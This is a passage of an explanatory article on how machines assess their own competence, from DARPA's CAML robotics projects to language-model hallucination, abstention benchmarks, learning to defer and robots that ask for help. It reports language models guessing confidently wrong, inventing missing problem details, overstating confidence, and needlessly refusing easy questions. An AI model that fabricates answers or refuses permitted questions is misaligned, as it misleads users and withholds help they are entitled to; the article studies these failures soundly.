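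DARPA returned to the problem because newer systems worked differently from CALO. CALO followed written procedures, so its monitor could estimate the chance of success from the probabilities of the individual steps. A neural network trained on examples has no such list, and its performance can drop when the weather or the light changes. According to DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), existing systems could not warn their users when this happened. The program's manager, Jiangying Zhou, wanted a machine to give a "competency statement" reporting how well it performs under given conditions and how much experience it has of them. DARPA's *CAML* adds that a system should have a record of the strategies it has learned and the situations they suit.

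SRI, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems won contracts worth $20.9 million in autumn 2019, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*. The plan was three years of research and a year of demonstrations on military platforms.

### Two vehicles on a rainy night

Zhou gave the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving vehicles at night in the rain. The first can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

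A confidence interval shows which true accuracies are reasonably compatible with a record. If a vehicle was right in a share p of n independent trials, one standard method (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table assumes 1,000 trials for the first vehicle and 99 for the second, and adds an invented third vehicle with a perfect but short record.

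| Vehicle | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| Second | 98 of 99 | 99% | 94.5% to 99.8% |
| Newcomer | 10 of 10 | 100% | 72.2% to 100% |

The rider should take the second vehicle, because the bottom of its range is above the top of the first vehicle's. It can't have had many fewer than 99 trials, since a record needs at least 67 to round to 99%. Even with 66 right out of 67, its range would start at 92.0%, still just above the top of the first vehicle's. The new vehicle has the highest accuracy of the three, but ten trials are too few to show that it is better than either of the others.

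### MindfuL's memory of conditions

BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed MindfuL, a separate program that monitors another machine-learning system. Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* describes how it works. While the other system trains, MindfuL groups features of each scene into topics, such as "dark", "rain" or "shiny", and records how well the system performed. In use, it compares incoming sensor data with this record and alerts the operator that the scene is unfamiliar if the mix of topics differs enough, as measured by a statistic called relative entropy.

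The operator sees statements about the current conditions and expected performance. In one example from BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020), the operator reads that the system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and that manual control is recommended. A second interface lets people review past experiences and attach readable labels to the topics.

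In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) tested BAE's approach on a neural network that estimated distances to obstacles for a simulated car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. Their system learned in which conditions the network performed well or badly. It also grouped the network's internal activity into "strategies". If the network responds to a dark scene with a strategy it normally uses only in sunshine, it is probably using the wrong one.

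In the program's second year, the system identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled the network's performance and predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time. Its performance estimates scored 99% when it could use all the conditions it had learned, but only 80% when it had to summarize them in a few combinations. This is a significant drawback because the program is meant to inform people, and an operator can read only the summary. Planer and Sierchio also define reliability as how often the network meets the operator's requirements, but they give no score for it. They measured the network's competence on its training images, where neural networks usually do better than on new ones.

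### ALPACA and a robot that avoids its weak spots

Charles River Analytics led ALPACA, another CAML project, with the University of Massachusetts at Amherst and the University of Texas at Austin. The company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an early experiment in a simple grid world, where an agent learned to keep well away from obstacles on slippery surfaces and to take the shortest path on normal ones. The researchers recovered both strategies from the agent's movements alone, so the method may also work on systems whose internal workings are inaccessible. ALPACA then uses probabilistic models of cause and effect to produce statements about how conditions affect performance. Its interface also recommends when an operator should make adjustments, according to the company's *ALPACA*.

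*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) lists ALPACA's contract number among its funding. The robot judges distances with a stereo camera, which can miss obstacles such as surfaces without texture. One neural network compares the stereo estimates with readings from a separate depth camera to learn which parts of an image are likely to produce wrong distances. A second network uses those parts to predict the probability of each class of navigation failure. Designers have to list a few classes of failure, such as collisions, but not their many causes.

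The robot adds these probabilities to its map and plans around them. Suppose a direct path takes 60 seconds but has a 20% chance of a failure that takes 300 seconds to fix. Its expected time is 60 + 0.2 × 300 = 120 seconds. A detour of 90 seconds with a 2% chance of the same failure has an expected time of 96 seconds, so the robot takes the detour. Rabiee and colleagues report that navigation failures fell by more than 80% compared with earlier planners that took competence into account. Those planners learned mainly from past failures at each location, so they had to fail at a location before they could learn to avoid it.

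### SRI's measures of an agent's competence

SRI's project included Melinda Gervasio, who had worked on the question catalog. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) describes an agent that fought battles in the video game StarCraft II and achieved its main objective in 36% of 1,000 runs. The researchers calculated several measures at each moment, including the agent's confidence in its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. They then grouped runs with similar measurements to find the conditions that affected the agent's competence.

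The agent did well when it acquired aircraft. When it acquired tanks, its confidence was low and its units wandered around, so it needed more training with them. But confidence was a poor guide to success, because it measures how strongly the agent prefers one action over the others, and the agent can strongly prefer a bad action. On a scale from −1 to 1, confidence averaged 0.36 in the main group of runs that the agent won with aircraft, and 0.31 in a group that included runs in which its infantry died attacking a secondary target. The estimate of future reward separated these groups better, at 0.04 for the first and −0.39 for the second.

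### Forecasting a task by simulation

DARPA also funded work by Nisar Ahmed's group at the University of Colorado Boulder. In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained a neural network to predict how a simulated machine and its surroundings would change after each action. Starting from the current situation, the network simulates the whole task many times. If the task succeeds in 83 of 100 simulations, the machine reports an 83% chance of success.

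In one test, a jointed arm had to push a ball to a target. Acharya and colleagues measured forecasts of the arm's success with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over 1,000 starting positions in each of three versions of the task, their model averaged 0.088, compared with 0.162 and 0.199 for two simpler models, and was also the best calibrated.

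Users could ask about outcomes other than success. For one starting position, the model gave an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would exceed 0.8 meters per second. DARPA also wanted such estimates to reflect gaps in the model's training data, but Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their model accounts only for randomness in the task. It could therefore give the same 83% whether it had trained on a thousand similar examples or none.

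### Did people choose better?

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) tested whether such reports help people. Each of 155 participants recruited online guided a simulated robot across a grid. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort the task. They could see only the parts of the map the robot had already come near.

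Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations and displayed its confidence in reaching the goal on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw random ratings instead. Every participant also did a set of tasks without ratings.

The payment rules penalized overcaution. Participants began each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each manual move. Driving 20 squares by hand therefore lost them 2 points, which was worthwhile only if automatic control had more than a 40% chance of failure (assuming the participant drove safely). A participant can't tell from a label such as "bad" whether the robot's chance of failure is above or below 40%.

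Participants failed significantly less often with genuine reports than without any (p < 0.0001), although they also aborted more tasks. The benefit was probably modest, since Conlon and colleagues give an effect size of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their other figures imply about 0.15. They also appear to have treated 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

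Participants took more control of the driving after a report of "bad" or "very bad" and left more of it to the robot after a better one. They tended to do this even when the reports were random, presumably because they had little to check them against. A wrong report can therefore be worse than none, since it may persuade a person to hand over a task that the robot will fail. The study did not measure how much harm the random reports did.

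Genuine reports did not significantly raise participants' stated trust in the robot, but good driving raised it greatly. A second online study, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), found that reports improved performance and the choice of control mode, and did increase trust.

### Conditions that nobody recorded

A competency statement can be accurate and still mislead if the record omits an important condition. Suppose the log of the second vehicle in Zhou's example does not include street lighting. The vehicle was right in all 95 trials on lit streets and in three of four on unlit ones. On an unlit street, the rider would see only the overall 99%, although the relevant record is three out of four, with an interval from 30% to 95%.

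MindfuL might catch this case, because it learns its topics from the images instead of relying on a list, so it could detect the darkness. It would not catch worn brakes, which don't change the image.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested a robot in conditions missing from its model of the world. The robot predicts its position at each moment and compares this with its actual position. Their measure, the surprise index, is the probability of an observation less likely than the actual one. Suppose the robot expects to be 5 meters along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 meter. If it is at 4 meters, the index is 0.32, which is unremarkable; at 3 meters, it is 0.046. When the index falls below a cut-off, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and updates its report.

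The researchers ran each condition 20 times in simulation and 20 times with a real wheeled robot, which drove over sandbags or encountered a cardboard box. The table gives the average index, where 1 means the observations matched the predictions.

| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
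| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index detected both surprises but does not identify their cause. The box carried a tag, which let the robot recognize it by camera and add it to the model. The new simulation then showed that the path was blocked. If the robot could not recognize an obstacle, it would leave the obstacle out of the new simulation too, and might report high confidence while standing in front of it.

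The index also covers only what the designers chose to monitor, in this case the robot's position. Smoke that blinded the camera without slowing the robot would not change the index. Each check took 0.003 seconds, but reassessment required a new set of simulations, which took an average of 46 seconds, too long for a vehicle in traffic.

In ten demonstrations, a box blocked the robot's path, the robot reported "very bad confidence", and a supervisor drove it around the box. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. The supervisor was Conlon, so the demonstrations don't show how an ordinary operator would respond. The demonstrations also did not include sandbags. On the real robot, sandbags had lowered the average index only to 0.60, so the demonstrations' cut-off of 0.05 might miss them.

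### The end of the program and later work

DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a notice from the Pentagon's operational testing office, still described the program as active in March 2023. DARPA's page now lists it as complete but gives no final results. The fullest contractor scores appear to be Planer and Sierchio's, which come from second-year work with a simulated car. They do not show whether operators of military machines made better decisions.

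The Colorado group developed its methods further in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which sets out five things for an agent to assess: the likely outcome, the quality of its planning, the accuracy of its model, whether it has understood the user's intent, and its past experience. The group had detailed methods for only the first two. The surprise index is an attempt at the third. Israelsen and colleagues warn that an agent's assessment of its own competence is generally hard to verify.

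Other researchers had robots act on such assessments directly. In *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024), a vehicle estimates which regions of a camera image its perception model handles poorly and rules out paths that lead near them. If no safe path remains, it backs up slightly and turns away.

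## Language models that answer, decline or pass the case on

The machines in DARPA's competency program had narrow jobs, such as steering around obstacles or pushing a ball, so their designers could test them in the conditions that mattered. A language model takes questions on any subject. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually from among the most likely.

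### Why a language model does not get stuck

A language model never reaches an impasse the way a Soar agent does, because its next-token probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, so it always has a token to pick. It produces "I don't know" only if training has made that continuation likely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a model that gives every string some probability will sometimes hallucinate, meaning it will produce a plausible falsehood.

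In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Their argument turns the model into a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Its test is an equal mix of true statements and random errors. If the judge often fails to tell them apart, the model must be giving a lot of probability to falsehoods, and so it will generate them. Roughly,

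rate of false output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge).

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small if possible errors far outnumber valid answers and the model is well calibrated. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from a pattern, so if the training text never mentions it, the judge's error rate is near the 50% expected by chance, and the bound on false output approaches 100%.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many never appear. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times in the text.

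A finished product can still avoid hallucination. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it imitates human writing poorly. Developers therefore have to move a model away from pure imitation during post-training, the later stages of training, and they need some sign of when it should decline to answer.

### Signals of doubt

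The easiest sign to compute is the probability the model gives to its own answer. This can work well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from 2023 showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. In free text, the probability is harder to interpret because it is split between different wordings. A model may give all its probability to answers that place a meeting on Tuesday, but divide it between "Tuesday", "on Tuesday" and "It's on Tuesday", with about a third each.

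Token probabilities also miss confident mistakes, including those that Simhi and colleagues found in models that had the right answer. They don't test whether an input is unfamiliar, which Chernova and Veloso's robot did.

A user who can't see the probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts, scores these statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that most models had calibration errors above 70% on it. A model that stated 90% confidence and was right 20% of the time would have an error of about that size. They also warn against using calibration error to measure hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

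Another approach is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagree. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model judged whether its own two answers agreed, and if they did, the first one counted. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
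|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It catches guesses, because a model that guesses a date will probably guess a different one next time, but it misses errors that the model repeats. GILA's learners also shared errors, and two answers from a single model are even more alike.

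Newer models' answers still vary. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right on every repetition. The best model scored 92.4%, so a model that answers an easy question correctly once may still get it wrong the next time.

The remaining signal comes from inside the model. A developer can record the model's internal activity on many questions, label each record by whether the answer was right, and train a small classifier to predict the label. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It found that their internal activity reflects whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't indicate when it can't. A classifier could detect this unreported signal. Training one requires labeled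 examples and access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. The classifier would also probably miss a falsehood repeated many times in the training text, since the model may process it much as it processes a fact.

### Why guessing pays

Language models often guess, even though they may have usable signals of their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

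Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Under this scoring, an answer earns p points on average and declining earns none, so it pays to answer whenever p is above zero. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). A benchmark designer who wants answers only above some confidence t can set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for the penalty:

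L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 75% it earns nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%. The 2026 paper has 3.)

Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is certain of 60 answers and has a 30% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. If it guesses on those 40, it gets 72 right and 28 wrong on average. Guessing therefore raises its score from 60 to 72 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lowers it to −12 if each one loses 3 points.

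This is Chow's rule in a different form. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess when a mistake does no harm and otherwise decline. They call this an open rubric.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini, also small, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made almost four times as many errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports similar error rates, 75% for o4-mini and 26% for GPT-5-mini.

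When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and slightly outscored o4-mini. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred than before, but got only about 6 of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it had originally chosen to answer was about 43%. So most of the questions it had declined were ones it would have gotten wrong, but declining still lowered its score on a benchmark that counts only right answers.

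The four larger models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the agreement check, so they would have done better to decline every question. Stating a penalty gives a model the correct cut-off, but the model still needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. Outside a test, users rarely state a penalty, so the model has to infer from the question how much harm a wrong answer would do. For example, a made-up weight limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

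### Questions that have no answer

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer that a model could in principle know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on sets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers made some by deleting the background from math and science problems. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

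Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from almost none to nearly all of these questions. The lowest rate was on medical cases with missing details. Model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), made almost no difference. The versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, even in math and science, where such training helps most. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often made up that information and then solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

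Doubts often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. When the researchers counted these doubts as abstentions, they caught more unanswerable questions but also flagged more answerable ones. A model that writes "wait" and rechecks itself at every step produces doubts about easy problems too.

To find out which stage of post-training reduces abstention, Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. The first two stages, which use example responses and then preferences between responses, improved abstention on most types of question. The last stage, reinforcement learning on math problems and on instructions that a program can check, reduced it. The scoring argument predicts this, since such training rewards a right answer and gives nothing for a justified refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest a similar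 explanation but did not test it.

Reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and suggests that they may use the extra time to recognize what they don't know. The type of question may explain the difference. Reasoning can help a model notice that it keeps arriving at different dates for an event. But if a math problem is missing a number, a model that has learned to always reach a solution may make one up. The companies also trained their models differently.

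Most of the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024, so its rates do not describe the models people use today. The comparison between training stages is more likely to still hold, because developers still train models on problems with checkable answers.

### Knowing more and guessing less

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a benchmark that does penalize errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and their instructions say that declining is better than a wrong answer. The net score is

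100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions).

A wrong answer therefore subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or given a partial one.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in early December 2026, with a score of 67. The remaining columns in the table are calculated from the published figures. The row for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from earlier results that Artificial Analysis published in 2026.

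| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus did, mainly because it knows more. On questions it can't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time, slightly more often than the older model. The comparison is rough because a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy, but the leading models' knowledge seems to have improved much faster than their ability to recognize what they don't know.

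Other developers have made a different trade-off. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates in December 2026, at 4%. They almost always decline when they lack an answer. Neither had one of the top three net scores, so neither can have answered more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate alone does not show good self-assessment, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. The next lowest rate, 8%, was that of LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably knows few of the answers. The net score has a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth in 2025.

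The size of the penalty can also change which model comes first. Suppose a cautious model gets 60% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and declines the rest. Its net score is 58, below Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If the penalty were 3 points per error instead of 1, the cautious model would score 54 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43, unless Claude Fable 5.2 declined more often when told of the higher penalty. The cautious model might suit a lawyer checking citations better than somebody collecting ideas for further research.

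### Does training to decline carry over?

Developers can teach a model to decline by training it on examples of declining, or by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer. But the model may learn to avoid certain topics rather than to recognize which questions it can't answer. If all the examples are about birthdays, it may decline every question about a birthday, even Einstein's, and still invent legal cases.

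There is little direct evidence on whether such training carries over to new subjects, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The early stages of Tülu's training improved abstention on most types of question but made it worse on problems with missing background. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training examples included too few such problems. They also cite several studies in which stated confidence generalized poorly, and another in which further training improved it.

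The habit of answering seems to spread more easily. Tülu's last training stage used only math and instructions that could be checked, yet it reduced abstention across the benchmark, and the two reasoning models got worse on every dataset. A direct test would be to train a model to decline questions in one subject, such as medicine, and test it in another, such as law. The test would have to count needless refusals as well as wrong answers, since a model could make fewer errors in law simply by refusing more questions of every kind.

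Instructing a model when to abstain takes fewer resources than training it to do so. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a prompt that described the situations in which they should not answer, the models abstained more often without a significant increase in needless refusals. The researchers doubt that this corrects the underlying weakness. A prompt can describe the kinds of question that call for caution, but the model still has to recognize them.

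Declining prevents wrong answers but also loses some right ones. On SimpleQA, the agreement check prevented 19 wrong answers per hundred questions for Gemini 3 Pro and lost 10 right ones. That is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. For GPT-5, the check prevented 30 errors and lost 7 right answers, so the break-even point is about a quarter. GPT-5-mini's own refusals prevented 56 wrong answers and lost about 6 right ones, which puts the break-even point at about a ninth.

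Users notice when a model declines an easy question, but they may never find out that a fluent answer was wrong. Developers who rely on users' reactions could therefore end up with a model that guesses too much, even if their benchmarks penalize errors.

### Learning where a person makes mistakes

When a chatbot declines to answer, its user has to look elsewhere. In a hospital or a content moderation team, a particular person takes over the case, and the system can learn how reliable that person is. A method called learning to defer does this by training a model on records of the person's decisions as well as on the right answers. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018.

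Let r be 0 if the model decides a case and 1 if the person does. The system's loss on that case is

(1 − r) × [model is wrong] + r × [person is wrong],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. The training tries to make the average loss as small as possible. Counts of mistakes jump between whole numbers, which makes them hard to optimize directly, so Mozannar and Sontag worked out a smoother substitute in 2020 that leads to the same best solution.

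Suppose a model and a radiologist share two X-rays, and one of the two must go to the radiologist.

| X-ray | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 60% |
| Second | 90% | 98% |

A system that uses only its own confidence hands over the first X-ray, and it and the radiologist together get an average of 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50 of the two X-rays right. A system that has also learned where the radiologist errs hands over the second, which raises the average to 0.70 + 0.98 = 1.68. The basic rule for asking a person uses a single figure for that person's accuracy, while learning to defer estimates it separately for each case.

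These methods usually assume that the person's accuracy does not depend on which cases the system hands over. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same*. They first examined which cases three deferral methods pass on. One uses only the model's confidence, another compares it with an estimate of the person's, and the third trains the model and the deferral rule together.

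On chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up about 3% of the training images, the researchers set each method to defer 10% of all cases. The methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare cases. This is reasonable, because a model has more trouble with what it has seldom seen, but it changes the mix of cases that reaches the person. For photographs of galaxies, the researchers deliberately made one class rare in the training data. Under the third method, that class's share of the deferred images rose from 51% to 90%.

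Next, 226 people each classified 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some saw a balanced set, and others saw a set made up mostly of one class. Those with the lopsided sets were less accurate on the more common class, whichever it was.

Pesenti and colleagues had also considered the opposite result, as when airport screeners miss weapons because weapons are so rare. But their further analysis supported an effect seen in multiple-choice exams, where students who have answered "B" several times in a row doubt themselves and switch to another letter. The participants apparently expected a more even mix and changed correct judgments to get one. This analysis was exploratory, and the task was chosen because it needs no expertise, so radiologists may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a system trained on a radiologist's ordinary work will overestimate that radiologist's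 accuracy on deferred cases. Telling people what mix to expect might help, but this experiment does not establish that.

A system can also leave every decision to the person and control only what information is shown. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date before trial. An algorithm showed its estimate only when that estimate was likely to be more accurate than the person's first guess. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the algorithm's estimate.

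Researchers have begun to apply deferral to language models. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers models that share experts whose time is limited. A general chatbot is harder to fit into this framework because it rarely has a record of its user's past decisions. The user is also often the wrong person to defer to. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a date in legal history presumably doesn't know it, so the chatbot should look it up or decline. But the dog's owner can find out what it weighs, so in that case the chatbot should ask.

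## Agents and robots that stop to ask during a task

An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running code, moving an object or sending an email. A chatbot that needs a dog's weight can ask for it before doing anything else, but an agent may turn out to need a fact after an hour of work, when its user has left. An agent's actions also change the situation it faces next, so one wrong guess can spoil later steps. Some designers have the agent measure its own uncertainty at each step. Others list in advance the kinds of action it must always ask about.

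### KnowNo's shortlist of actions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In the paper's example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

The language model first writes four candidate actions, labeled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses the right option, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring letters works better than scoring whole sentences, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

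The scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cut-off from cases with known answers. The researchers collect N of these calibration cases and record the score that the model gave to the right action in each. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the N scores from highest to lowest, and use the score in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

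as the cut-off. In a new case, the robot keeps every option that scores at least that much. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the list, and the person stops the robot if the right action isn't there.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and the target is 85%, so k = 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the three lowest scores for the right action are 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08, the cut-off is the 17th highest score, 0.22. With a target of 95%, k is 19 and the cut-off falls to 0.08.

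| Option | Score | Kept at 85% | Kept at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | yes | yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.34 | yes | yes |
| Put the plastic bowl beside the microwave | 0.10 | no | yes |
| Open the microwave and wait | 0.05 | no | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | no | no |

With either target, the robot asks which option the person meant. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might have scored 0.93 and the robot would have gone ahead. A stricter target lowers the cut-off, so the lists get longer and the robot asks more often.

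If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The robot loses the right action only if that score is in the bottom three places, which has a probability of 3/20, so it keeps the right action with a probability of 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are poor. An unlucky set of calibration cases can still give a bad cut-off, so Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and made the cut-off strict enough to hold for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

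Jobs with several steps need one more adjustment. A robot that is right 85% of the time at each of three independent steps gets the whole job right only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore takes the lowest score given to any correct action in each calibration job, and calculates the cut-off from these scores so that the target applies to the whole job.

### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that uses the model's scores without adjusting them, adding options to the list from the highest score down until their total passes a chosen level. In simulations with ambiguous instructions such as "move a few blocks", KnowNo stayed closest overall to its target success rate of 85%. In the most ambiguous setting, it needed up to 24% less help than the simpler method at some success rates.

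The researchers also tested two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model had been given. The other moved and threw away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted the simpler method so that its plans would be right as often as KnowNo's.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
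| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | never |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo nearly doubled the completion rate in the sorting task, but it asked at least one question in 92% of the jobs. The researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot given clearer ones would ask less often. The experiment used PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and a current model would probably do better without help.

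When the researchers substituted GPT-3.5, it favored the letters D and E whatever the options were. Its plans were still right 87% of the time in the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model. Conformal prediction makes up for a model's poor self-assessment by having the robot ask more questions.

### Cases unlike the calibration cases

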